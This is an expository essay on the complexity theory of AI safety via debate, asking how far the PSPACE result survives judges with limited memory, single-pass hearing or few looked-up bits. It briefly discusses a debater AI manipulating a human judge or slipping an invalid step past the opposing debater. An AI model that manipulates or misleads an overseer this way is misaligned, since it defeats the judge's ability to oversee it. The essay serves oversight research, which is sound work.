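# Does the PSPACE argument for AI debate survive judges with limited memory and attention?

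## The PSPACE argument and what it asks of the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, normally a person, and training rewards the one the judge picks. Much of the proposal's theoretical appeal comes from the paper's theorem that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge with fairly modest computing power can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems.

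The judge in that theorem makes no mistakes and can remember and check the whole transcript (everything the two debaters have said, in order). People and language models often can't do that with a long argument. How far the theorem applies to them depends on which of the judge's abilities the proof uses.

### The proposal

In a debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, up to some limit. The judge reads all this and names a winner, and the game is zero-sum. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question.

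"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday, with one debater proposing Alaska and the other Bali. Bali is ahead because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater mentions the beaches, the fact that it is February, or Hawaii. The full case for an answer is a tree containing every point, every reply to it, every reply to those replies and so on, and a debate follows a single path down that tree. If both debaters are strong, each picks the branch that most damages the other's case, so that path is evidence about the whole tree.

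This is why Irving and colleagues expect debates to be short. They think long arguments are long mostly because they branch. Even a long unbranched chain of reasoning can be shortened by stating the conclusion of the first half and then choosing which half to examine.

### P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the question, usually written as n bits. A "problem" here is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. Four classes matter for debate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines them roughly like this:

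- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n (n² or n³, say, as opposed to 2ⁿ).
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding values that make a logical formula true may take a long search, but checking a proposed set of values is quick.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Since the algorithm can wipe and reuse its memory, it may run for exponentially many steps.
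- EXPTIME (the Encyclopedia writes EXP) contains the problems solvable in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. It comes into the theory of debate with messages that one debater can hide from the other.

Each class contains the one before it, but little is known about whether they are different. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, though most complexity theorists expect it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME and that PSPACE is larger than L, the class of problems solvable in logarithmic space. Logarithmic space is working memory that grows only as log n, which is enough for a fixed number of counters or pointers.

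When a limit on the judge reduces the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to P, as happens with one kind of forgetful judge, this is a loss only if P and PSPACE differ. Debate's advantage over an unaided judge depends on the same condition. A polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in P alone, so if P equaled PSPACE, the debaters would add nothing to what the judge could in principle decide.

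### The proof on a small formula

To get a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. With no debaters, the algorithm can solve the problems in P. With one debater, who supplies certificates, it can solve those in NP. Letting a second debater reply takes it one level higher in what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, and each extra turn adds another level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. Theorem 1 of the paper states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play over that many turns solves it.

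The proof leans on a much older result. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed in 1973 that an algorithm can translate any PSPACE problem, in polynomial time, into the question whether some quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula has true-or-false variables, each governed by "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀). It is therefore enough to show that debate settles formulas of this kind, and a small one shows how:

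$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \exists z:\quad (x \lor y)\ \land\ (\lnot y \lor z)\ \land\ (y \lor \lnot z)$$

Is there a value of x such that, whatever y is, some value of z makes all three clauses true? The prover argues yes and chooses the ∃ variables, x and z. The refuter argues no and chooses the ∀ variable, y. They choose in the order of the quantifiers, so the debate is three bits long.

The prover should set x true, which satisfies the first clause whatever y and z are. The second and third clauses both hold exactly when y and z are equal. The prover picks z after seeing y, so it sets z equal to y and wins. If the prover instead sets x false, the refuter sets y false, and the first clause fails whatever z is.

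Now make the prover choose z before the refuter chooses y. The clauses are the same, but the formula has become false, because the refuter can always set y to the opposite of z. The debate gets this case right as well. In general "there is" amounts to "the prover can choose" and "for all" to "whatever the refuter chooses", so the formula is true exactly when the prover has a winning strategy. That is the whole proof. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same game with players called Verifier and Falsifier.)

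At the end the judge holds the values of x, y and z and tests every clause. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ ways the game could have gone, and the judge looks at only one of them. But it needs all 100 values from that play, and it has to go through the full list of clauses. In the toy formula the judge could forget x as soon as it had heard y, since x occurs only in the first clause. This doesn't work in general for larger formulas, because a clause can contain both the first variable and the last.

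A debate of polynomial length can settle a computation that runs for exponentially many steps because each round halves the part in dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose the prover claims seven. It has to split the claim between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so the refuter disputes the second. The prover then says there is one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the refuter disputes the latter. The prover says there is one among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15, and the refuter disputes the last pair. To defend it, the prover has to call 14 or 15 prime. The judge checks that single number, finds that it isn't prime, and the prover loses.

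Sixteen numbers took four halvings, and the 2ⁿ numbers of n bits take n. The same method works on any deterministic process whose state at each moment has polynomial size. The prover says what the state was at the midpoint, the refuter picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step.

The prime debate requires less memory from the judge than the formula debate. At each turn the judge needs to remember only the range in dispute and the number claimed for it. So the memory a judge needs depends on the protocol as well as the problem. But storing those two items still takes on the order of n bits, far more than a logarithmic-space judge could hold.

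PSPACE is also the upper bound, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who would win any such debate by searching the tree of possible plays one branch at a time and reusing its memory.

### What "polynomial-time judge" lumps together

A judge that can take polynomially many steps gets several resources besides time. A real judge may lack any one of these while having plenty of the rest.

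| Resource | What the judge in Theorem 1 has | Which everyday limit cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Any number of steps up to a polynomial in n | Limited attention |
| Working memory: bits the judge can store and change, not counting the question | Room for the whole transcript | Limited memory |
| Freedom to re-read | Unlimited | Limited memory, if statements are gone once heard |
| Places read | All of them | Limited attention |
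| Secrecy of coins | None needed, since the judge tosses no coins | Neither |

Judges can be limited in different ways. A one-pass judge has little working memory and takes in the transcript once, in order, like a juror who listens to a long hearing without taking notes. A look-up judge can open any page of the transcript but only a few of them, like an official who has the complete written record and twenty minutes to spend on it. The theorems about these two judges are quite different, so it is a mistake to assume that a result about the look-up judge also holds for the one-pass judge.

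Debate works well for a judge who can read only a small part of the transcript. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) shows that a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE while reading a constant number of bits of the debate, provided it tosses a number of coins proportional to log n. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure human oversight by the number of bits the judge reads, and show that on the order of log n bits are enough without any coin tosses. Their method is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to one alleged error. Both results require someone to store the transcript and the judge to be able to jump to any place in it.

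Randomness can partly make up for a judge's limited working memory. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* (2015) shows that a judge with logarithmic space and polynomial time can check debates for every problem in PSPACE if it has a logarithmic number of random bits.

Secrecy belongs on the list because the judge's coin flips can be more useful when the debaters don't see them. A debater who doesn't know where the judge will look has to be consistent everywhere. How much this matters depends on the judge's memory. Gezer and Say (2023) recall in *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* that in interactive proofs, where the judge faces a single prover, hiding the coins lets a judge with constant working memory verify more problems, and that this advantage disappears without the space limit. A theorist can therefore ignore secrecy in that setting if the judge has polynomial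 time and space, but not when studying judges with little memory.

How much limited attention hurts also depends on what the debaters may say. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who has the "patience" for only 2N pieces of evidence, N from each debater, and can verify just one of them. The debaters can only reveal elementary facts about the world, one at a time. In that model, debate leads to the truth whenever the answer depends on at most N facts, because either debater can present all of them. If the answer depends on more than N facts, the guarantee can fail. The prime count depends on the status of all sixteen numbers, yet the dispute took only four rounds, because the prover had to commit to statements about whole ranges and the refuter could trace a false one to a single number.

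### Short statements and the human judge in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory idealises the human judge. They call the complexity results "analogies only", and in their closing list of future work they note that the theory treats judges as "limited but free of error". Assuming freedom from error is a large idealisation. A judge who tests each clause correctly 99 times in 100, with independent errors, gets through a hundred clauses without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

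"AI safety via debate" proposes that debaters make short statements, each about the length of a moderate sentence. One reason is that a debate follows a single line of argument. The other is the worry that a very capable system might manipulate a person through text alone. The paper considers this unlikely with one short sentence, and the hope is that a long attempt would give the other debater time to point it out. The paper also calls for few statements. If the last one still swings the judge's opinion, the debate hasn't worked.

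The question itself may be far too big to show to anyone, as with the paper's examples of a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky and the whole internet. The debaters then reveal small parts of it, which works only if they can't fake those parts. The paper's one completed experiment is an extreme version of this, in which the judge was a small image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random nonzero pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a label and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

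These results are better than they may look, because the honest debater had to defeat all nine possible lies. The commitment mattered a lot, since the six-pixel figure was 74.4% without it. But this judge could easily remember six pixels, and the debaters could not misreport them. The experiment tests how a judge copes with seeing little, so it has no bearing on a judge who forgets.

Irving and colleagues address forgetting in a different passage, where they imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the person can follow only "sliding windows of 3 statements at a time". They argue that such a judge is still powerful in theory. For example, an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and then looking at the final score. More generally, they write, debate still reaches PSPACE "as long as the statements have polynomial size".

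The argument depends mostly on that proviso. In Go, each board position already reflects all the earlier moves, so comparing neighbouring positions is enough. In the formula game, the debaters could achieve the same by repeating all the values set so far in each statement. But the statements would then get longer as the question grows, and even three of them could contain a huge number of bits. If each statement has to be one sentence of moderate length, it can't repeat everything that came before, and this argument for PSPACE no longer works. The theorem is therefore compatible with short statements and with a three-statement window taken separately, but the paper doesn't show that a judge can have both. Irving and colleagues add that windowed judging "feels less natural" and that people working this way may make more errors.

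The paper also raises doubts about whether the judge can understand the debate. Suppose the dispute is over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, the other says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one inference simple enough to check by its logical form. The paper leaves it to experiment whether people can check inferences containing words they don't know, and whether a debater could slip in an invalid step that looks valid without the other debater noticing.

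Irving and colleagues draw from the theorem the idea that there is some threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' capacity limits debate. They don't claim that people are above it. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and to counter this they suggest majority votes among several judges, more weight for better judges, clearer instructions, and practice. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the threshold idea alongside the complexity-class analogy, crediting the threshold to a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell.

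### Growth with n, and one particular judge

Theorem 1 is a statement about what happens as questions get longer without end. No person or model is that sort of object.

The definitions of these classes put no limit on constant factors or on the degree of the polynomial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an algorithm needing n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial although nobody could run it, while one needing 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as exponential but would be usable on ordinary inputs. A polynomial-time judge could therefore still take too long to be practical.

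Memory has the same problem. If a judge can keep exactly 1,000 bits in mind (an invented number) and a question is n = 1,000,000 bits long, log₂ n is about 20, so the judge's memory is about 50 times log₂ n. It is also the square root of n and a thousandth of n, so this single case is consistent with logarithmic, square-root or linear growth. "Logarithmic space" describes how the memory supplied grows with n, but a given person has a fixed amount.

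The growth rate still affects how soon a judge with fixed memory runs out. If a protocol needs the judge to hold n bits for a question with n variables, the 1,000-bit judge is overwhelmed once questions have more than 1,000 variables. If another protocol needs 10 log₂ n bits, the same judge can handle up to 2¹⁰⁰ variables, far more than any practical question would have. But that limit depends on the factor of 10, which a bound that gives only the order of growth leaves unspecified. If the factor were 10 million, the judge couldn't handle even two variables.

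The theorem allows a different judge to be chosen for each problem. For formulas, the designer writes a judge that tests clauses. The designer can't write a human judge, but can provide instructions and some training. The proof doesn't cover whether these would make a person's judgement about a holiday or an immigration policy anything like as reliable as a test of clauses.

Negative results also have limits, because the standard complexity classes concern the worst case. A theorem that some weak judge can't handle every problem in PSPACE leaves open how well that judge does on the questions people actually ask it. For example, no known algorithm for the satisfiability of logical formulas is fast on every formula, but existing ones run in polynomial time on many of the formulas that come up in practice.

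## Theorems on a judge who hears the debate once and remembers little

In the formula game, the judge has to remember every value the debaters chose. If the judge hears the debate only once and its working memory grows as log n, two optimal debaters can lead it to the right answer on exactly the problems in P. This class is smaller than PSPACE, assuming the two differ, and an ordinary polynomial-time computer could solve the same problems without debaters.

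Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved this result about an abstract kind of computer in *Alternation* (1981), long before AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also credits that paper with the idea of debaters with unlimited computing power convincing a polynomial-time judge.

### The one-pass judge as a machine

Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz define the one-pass judge in *The Complexity of Debate Checking*. The judge has some working memory and can re-read the question as often as it likes, but it can read the transcript only once, in order. The prover and the refuter take turns adding one symbol at a time from a fixed alphabet, and each sees everything the other has said. The judge stays silent and, in the version relevant here, uses no randomness.

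The messages have to be this short for the memory count to be accurate, since a judge that took in a whole speech at once would need memory to store it. The model also allows debates that never end, because a debater with a losing case may try to stall.

Chandra and colleagues studied the alternating Turing machine, a theoretical computer program that has several possible next steps at some points. Each branching is either existential, where the program accepts if at least one continuation accepts, or universal, where it accepts only if all of them do. These branchings express "there is" and "for all" in a computation.

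Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz prove in their first two lemmas that alternating machines and one-pass judges of complete-information debates are equivalent. A judge can simulate an alternating machine by having the prover choose the branch at each existential step and the refuter choose it at each universal step, each using their next symbol. If a debater names a branch that doesn't exist, the judge declares the other debater the winner. An alternating machine can simulate a judge by replacing each reading of a symbol with a branching over all the symbols that debater could have sent, existential on the prover's turn and universal on the refuter's. The machine needs one extra bit to track whose turn it is. Neither simulation changes the time or memory by more than a constant factor, so every theorem about alternating machines is also a theorem about debates.

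### Solving the debate backwards

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a row of 100, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The prover plays first and claims it can force a win. To follow the game, a judge has to remember how many stones are left and whose turn it is, which takes eight bits.

Play can go in about 5.7 × 10²⁰ different ways, but the judge can only be in about 200 situations. Working backwards from the end of the game, it is easy to find who wins from each of them without a debate. With one or two stones left, the player to move wins. With three left, any move leaves one or two, so the player to move loses. Continuing upwards, the player to move loses at every multiple of three and wins everywhere else. The prover therefore wins from 100 by taking one stone, which leaves 99.

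The proof for log-memory judges does the same thing for every possible debate. Call a complete snapshot of the judge a configuration. It consists of the judge's internal state, its place on the question, the contents of its memory and its place in that memory. If the program has q internal states and the memory has s bits, the number of configurations is at most

$$q \cdot (n+2) \cdot s \cdot 2^{s}$$

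where the 2 is for the markers at the two ends of the question. When s is c·log₂ n, the last factor is n^c, so the whole product grows only polynomially.

A computer can therefore list all the configurations and mark those where the judge accepts as wins for the prover and those where the judge rejects as losses. It then sweeps through the list repeatedly, marking more configurations, until a sweep changes nothing. On the prover's turn, a configuration is a win if some next configuration is a win, and a loss if all of them are losses. On the refuter's turn, the same rule applies with wins and losses swapped. Every sweep before the last marks at least one new configuration, so there can't be more sweeps than configurations, and the total work is polynomial. From a configuration left unmarked, play can go on forever, so the prover can't force a win there either.

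This works because what the debaters said earlier can affect the outcome only through the few bits the judge kept. Two debates that leave the judge in the same configuration are therefore interchangeable from then on, however different they were. If the judge stores the whole transcript, almost every different debate leaves it in a different configuration, and the list of configurations becomes exponentially long.

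A judge's limited memory also limits how long a debate has to be. If the prover can force a win, it can do so without repeating a configuration. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, considers an alternating machine whose only memory is its q internal states and k pointers into a question of length n. The machine has q·(n+2)^k configurations, and by an earlier theorem of K. N. King, a prover that can win needs no more steps than that. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* adds that a judge with logarithmic memory can keep a counter and cut off any debate that runs too long. The judge therefore decides the same problems with or without a polynomial time limit.

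The judge could not do the backward solving itself, because the list of marks takes up polynomial memory and the judge has only logarithmic memory.

### Why the judge gets all of P

The backward solution shows that the judge can't decide any problem outside P. To show that the judge can decide every problem in P, Chandra and colleagues have the debaters argue about the history of a computation, one cell at a time.

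Suppose a program solves the problem in T steps. Write out its history as a grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each place in the program's memory. The top row holds the question. What any other cell contains depends on only a few cells in the row above, four in Chandra and colleagues' encoding. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The prover names a row and column where, it claims, the program accepts.
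2. It says what the four cells above contain. The judge checks that these contents would produce the claimed one under the program's rules.
3. The refuter picks one of the four to dispute. The judge forgets the others.
4. They repeat this until they reach the top row, where the judge looks at the question.

If the prover's first claim is false, any four answers that pass the judge's check must include a false one. The refuter disputes a false answer, and the prover has the same problem in the next row. Eventually the prover has to make a false claim about the question itself. If the first claim is true, the prover can tell the truth throughout.

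The judge never remembers more than a row number, a column number and a handful of symbols. For a grid with a million rows and a million columns, each number takes 20 bits, but the debate can last up to a million rounds. The halving method from the 2018 debate paper would locate the disputed step in about 20 rounds, though the prover would have to state whole rows of up to a million symbols each, and the judge would have to remember them.

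Debaters can also save a forgetful judge time on problems it could solve alone. The 2002 chapter *Alternating Choices* gives the example of palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. If a refuter names the position of an alleged mismatch, the judge only needs to compare that symbol with its mirror image, which takes logarithmic memory and linear time. With a prover but no refuter, the judge's time multiplied by its memory must grow at least as fast as n², where n is the length of the string. Ignoring constant factors, a judge with 20 bits of memory would then need on the order of 50 billion steps to check a string of a million symbols, instead of a million steps.

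### The general law, and judges with almost no memory

Both halves of the proof work for larger memories. More bits give more configurations to solve backwards, and they also give longer pointers into a longer computation. The result is that, for any memory bound s(n) of at least log n,

$$\text{one-pass debates with memory } O(s) \;=\; \mathsf{DTIME}(2^{O(s)})$$

where the right-hand side is the class of problems that an ordinary deterministic computer can solve, with no debaters, in time 2 to the power of some constant times s. Doubling the memory roughly squares the time.

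A 30-bit memory has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible states. Multiplying by the judge's 1,000 possible positions in a 1,000-symbol question and 30 positions in its memory gives roughly 32 trillion configurations, times the number of internal states. A large computer could still work through that. But 300 bits, enough for only about 40 characters of plain text, give 2 × 10⁹⁰ memory states. Backward solving is therefore infeasible in practice for a judge with anything like a person's memory, though still possible in theory. So the theorem doesn't show that debaters would be useless to an overseer facing a hard question.

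At the other extreme, a judge whose memory doesn't grow at all gains no new problems from debate. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, list this among the known facts about alternating machines. Such a judge decides only the regular languages, the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can settle in one left-to-right reading of the question. Whether a string contains an even number of 1s is regular, but whether it is a palindrome isn't. The refuter could still stop this judge at a bad symbol, but the judge has no way to count its way to the mirror image. (This changes if the judge has secret coins.)

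Debate can still save such a judge memory. Chandra and colleagues compare machines that read the question once from left to right and have no memory beyond their states. They show that an ordinary machine can need as many as 2^(2^k) states to replace an alternating machine with k states, or about 4.3 billion when k is five.

### How much each debater adds

The log-memory result looks less bleak beside what the same judge could do alone. Here is what different judges can decide with no debaters, with a prover only, and with both:

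| Judge | Alone | With a prover | With both debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant memory | Regular | Regular | Regular |
| Logarithmic memory | L | NL | P |
| Polynomial time | P | NP | PSPACE |
| Polynomial memory, no time limit | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |

NL is the logarithmic-memory counterpart of NP. A typical NL problem is whether a driver can get from one junction to another in a network of one-way streets. The prover names the junctions along a route, and the judge, who hears the route once, checks each street against the map while remembering only the current junction. If the judge could reread the prover's message, it could check the values of variables in a logical formula, and a prover with no opponent would be enough for it to verify any problem in NP.

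Adding the refuter turns the route into a game. The debaters take turns choosing the next street, and the prover tries to force the car to reach its destination. Deciding whether the prover can do this is as hard as any problem in P, yet the judge still needs to remember only the current junction and whose turn it is.

So debate helps the log-memory judge if L differs from P, and the polynomial-time judge if P differs from PSPACE. Since L is smaller than PSPACE, at least one of these differences must exist, so debate lets at least one of the two judges decide more problems.

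The number of speeches also affects what a judge can decide. Suppose a debate has a fixed number of speeches, say six, each of any length. Complexity theorists expect each additional speech to let a polynomial-time judge decide more problems. For a log-memory judge, Chandra and colleagues found that a machine working alone, with memory of order (log n)², can decide every problem that such debates let the judge decide, a result they called "perhaps surprising". Immerman and Szelepcsényi later proved a theorem that places all these problems in NL. The refuter therefore doesn't help a log-memory judge decide any new problems unless the number of exchanges grows with the question, so the million-round debate about a grid needed many exchanges as well as length.

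### How much memory restores PSPACE

The formula game is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and any other PSPACE problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. A one-pass judge can write down each variable's value as it hears it, then check the clauses, re-reading the formula as needed. A formula has at least as many symbols as variables, so memory linear in the length of the question is enough.

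Padding can reduce the memory needed to below linear. If we add meaningless filler to a formula of m symbols until the question has m³ symbols, the judge still has to remember at most m values, but m is now only the cube root of the question's length, n. A polynomial-time algorithm can add the filler, so the padded problem is still PSPACE-complete. More filler gives the same result for the tenth root of n, and the same method works for any other fixed positive power.

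This result depends partly on measuring memory relative to the length of the padded input. Adding a billion symbols to a 1,000-symbol formula doesn't reduce the number of bits the judge needs, so the result does not show that a person with a bad memory can judge PSPACE-complete problems if the briefing is padded enough. It also does not show that cube-root memory is enough for every problem in PSPACE. Translating another problem into a formula may turn n symbols into n⁶, and the judge may then have to remember far more than n values.

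Below the fixed powers of n, the general law gives evidence that no PSPACE-complete problem is within reach. Memory of order (log n)^k for a constant k gives the problems solvable in time 2^O((log n)^k), which is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If one PSPACE-complete problem were in that class, the translations would bring all of PSPACE in with it. Nobody has ruled this out, but most theorists would be astonished. For a question of a million symbols, the growth rates look like this, with constant factors set to one:

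| Memory | Bits | Possible contents | Problems decided with both debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| log n | 20 | 10⁶ | P |
| (log n)² | 400 | 10¹²⁰ | Some quasi-polynomial-time problems |
| √n | 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | Include some PSPACE-complete problems |
| n | 1,000,000 | 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | Include the formula game |

The same argument covers every memory bound that grows more slowly than every fixed power of the question's length, n. If a judge with so little memory could decide a PSPACE-complete problem, all of PSPACE would be solvable in subexponential time. So the drop happens roughly where memory stops growing as a power of n.

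This bears on the 2018 debate paper's suggestion that a person could judge a long debate through a sliding window of three statements. Suppose each statement contains at most on the order of log n bits, and the judge reads the windows in order, carrying nothing else forward except perhaps a few counters. This judge makes one pass with logarithmic memory, so debates with it can decide only problems in P. The paper's claim about PSPACE allows much longer statements.

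All of this also depends on the judge being unable to reread the transcript. The judge studied by Brown-Cohen and colleagues reads only about log n bits, but it avoids this drop because it can look up those bits anywhere in a stored transcript.

### Polynomial memory without a time limit

A judge with polynomial memory and no time limit can decide every problem in EXPTIME. This follows from the general law, since 2 to the power of a polynomial is exponential time. The polynomial-time judge of the PSPACE theorem can also use polynomial memory, but its debates must end in polynomial time, so it can't decide every problem in EXPTIME unless EXPTIME and PSPACE are equal.

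The grid debate gets its extra power from pointers, since a judge with polynomial memory can hold pointers into a grid with exponentially many rows and columns. The debaters can therefore settle what an exponential-time program would output, but they have to work back through the grid row by row. If the grid has 2⁶⁰ rows, the judge needs only two 60-bit pointers and a few symbols, but the debate could take 36 years at a billion rounds per second.

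Halving doesn't help here because the prover would have to state the program's whole memory at a given moment. A program that runs for exponentially many steps may fill exponentially much memory, and then even one such statement is too long for the judge.

Some board games have the same structure. Chandra and colleagues mention results by Stockmeyer and Chandra, and by Kasai, Adachi and Iwata, showing that determining who has a winning strategy takes exponential time for some two-player games. A judge of such a game must remember little more than the current position, but there can be exponentially many positions, and a winning strategy may have to pass through a huge number of them.

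A cleverer protocol very probably can't shorten all these debates to polynomial length. If one could, the search that keeps polynomial-length debates within PSPACE would work on these too, and EXPTIME would equal PSPACE. A judge with polynomial memory and unlimited time can solve every problem in PSPACE alone, so it needs debaters only for problems beyond PSPACE, where the debates may be exponentially long. A judge who can hear only polynomially many statements is limited to PSPACE, however large its polynomial memory.

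## Theorems on a judge who looks up a few places in a written transcript

A judge with logarithmic memory who hears the debate once can decide only the problems in P. With the same amount of memory, a judge who can reread a written transcript of the debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

### Re-reading restores PSPACE

In the formula game, a judge with a written transcript can check who won without memorizing the values the debaters chose. It looks up the variables in the first clause until it finds one that makes the clause true, then moves on to the next clause. If it gets through all of them, the prover wins. The judge stores only which clause it is on, its position in that clause, and which variable it is looking up. For a formula of a million symbols, each of these takes about 20 bits, so the judge needs roughly 60 bits, whereas a judge who wrote down every value as it heard it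 might need hundreds of thousands.

Other PSPACE problems have debates with polynomial-time judges, who may need a lot of memory for their calculations. The prover can write those calculations into the transcript too, as successive snapshots of such a judge's memory. The forgetful judge then checks, a few symbols at a time, that each snapshot follows from the one before, and rules against the prover if it finds a mistake. *Counting in logarithmic space* (Gutiérrez, Ikenmeyer and Panova, 2026) describes the same trick for a log-memory judge who faces only a prover and can re-read its message.

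Re-reading a polynomial-length transcript can't take the judge beyond PSPACE. A judge with so little memory has only polynomially many configurations, even counting its place in the transcript, so it either finishes in polynomial time or loops forever.

Two readings are enough. A standard translation gives every clause of the formula at most three variables. After the debaters have set all the variables, the refuter names one clause that it claims is false. On the first reading, the judge remembers only the number of that clause. On the second, it picks out the values of that clause's variables and checks whether they satisfy it. If the formula is true, the prover can satisfy every clause, so the refuter has no false clause to name. If the formula is false, the refuter can make some clause false and then name it.

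A judge who reads the transcript once, from back to front, can do the same. So listening to a debate as it happens is difficult partly because the judge learns which clause matters only after hearing the values.

Extra readings help the judge much less when there is no refuter. Gutiérrez and colleagues note that a log-memory judge who reads a prover's message any constant number of times can verify no more than one who reads it once. The prover can announce in advance what the judge's memory will contain after each reading, and the judge can then carry out all the readings in parallel and check that each ends with the announced contents. This doesn't work in a debate, because the judge's memory after the first reading depends on what the refuter says after the prover's announcement.

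### Counting the bits a judge reads

The judge who tests every clause needs very little memory but a lot of time. But if the refuter names a clause, a judge who can open the transcript anywhere needs to read only the clause's number, the clause itself and three values.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce a measure of this kind of economy, which they call *Debate Query Complexity*, or DQC. Take a function f that assigns the answer 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to every question x of n bits. The refuter writes bits α₁, α₂ and so on, the prover writes β₁, β₂ and so on, and they alternate for k rounds. A judge M then reads some of the bits and gives a verdict. DQC(f) is the smallest number ℓ for which there is a debate where M never reads more than ℓ bits and

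$$f(x)=1 \iff \forall \alpha_1\, \exists \beta_1 \cdots \forall \alpha_k\, \exists \beta_k:\; M(x,\alpha,\beta)=1$$

The debater who is right can always force the right verdict. The judge uses no randomness and can choose each place to read based on what it has already read. Each bit it reads counts the same, whether it comes from the question or the transcript. The transcript's length and the debaters' work don't count.

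### Cross-examination of a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues get their main bound from cross-examination, which is easiest to see on a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. The circuit below has four gates and works out whether at least two of the bits a, b and c are 1. Suppose a is 1 and b and c are 0, so the right answer is no, and the prover argues for yes by writing down a value for every gate.

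| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Prover's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a AND b | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a OR b | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | c AND gate 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (output) | gate 1 OR gate 3 | 0 | 1 |

The refuter points to gate 3. The judge reads the two bits that give the gate's number, then the prover's values for gates 3 and 2, then bit c of the question. The AND of 0 and 1 isn't 1, so the prover loses after the judge has read five bits.

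The prover could have put its false claim at a different gate, but it could not have avoided making one. If every claimed value followed from the two inputs to its gate, then all the values would be correct, starting with the gates that read the question and ending with the output. A false output therefore requires at least one gate where the error shows up locally, and checking a gate takes three bits wherever it is. An honest prover's circuit has no such gate, so the refuter can't win. (If the prover writes a 0 at the output, against its own case, the refuter points there.) The judge needs log₂(size) bits to learn which gate is in dispute, where size means the number of gates, so

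$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2(\text{size}) + 3$$

This is pointless for a three-bit question, because the judge could read the whole question and still read fewer bits. But the question could be whether a string of a million bits has an odd number of 1s. A circuit can compute this with 999,999 gates that each output 1 if exactly one of their inputs is 1. The judge then needs to read 23 bits instead of a million.

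The same paper gives another bound, based on a circuit's depth, meaning the number of gates on its longest path. The debaters start at the output gate and move back through the circuit one gate at a time, and at each gate one of them picks the input that supports its case. The judge reads their choices and then one bit of the question, for a total of depth + 1 bits. This works well only for shallow circuits. If a circuit has n² gates and depth n, the judge reads n + 1 bits this way, compared with 2 log₂ n + 3 under cross-examination.

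### Compressing any judge

Cross-examination can also check a calculation that the judge would otherwise do itself. Suppose that in an ordinary debate the judge would read the entire transcript and do a long calculation, which a circuit of m gates could perform. After the debate, one debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to an alleged error. By the same argument as before, the judge needs to read only log₂(m) + 3 bits to reach the verdict it would have reached by reading the transcript and doing the calculation.

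Repeating the compression doesn't reduce the number of bits the judge reads. Describing a judge that reads ℓ bits may take a circuit of 2^ℓ gates, and compressing that circuit gives a judge that reads ℓ + 3 bits.

This lemma holds however the original judge decides, as long as the debaters know the judge's decision procedure as a circuit, gate by gate. They can know this circuit for a formula-checker, but nobody has one for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, such as large language models, among their open problems.

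The lemma gives half of the paper's main theorem, that the functions with DQC of order log n are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge. A circuit of n^c gates, for some constant c, can simulate that judge, so after compression the judge reads c·log₂ n + 3 bits.

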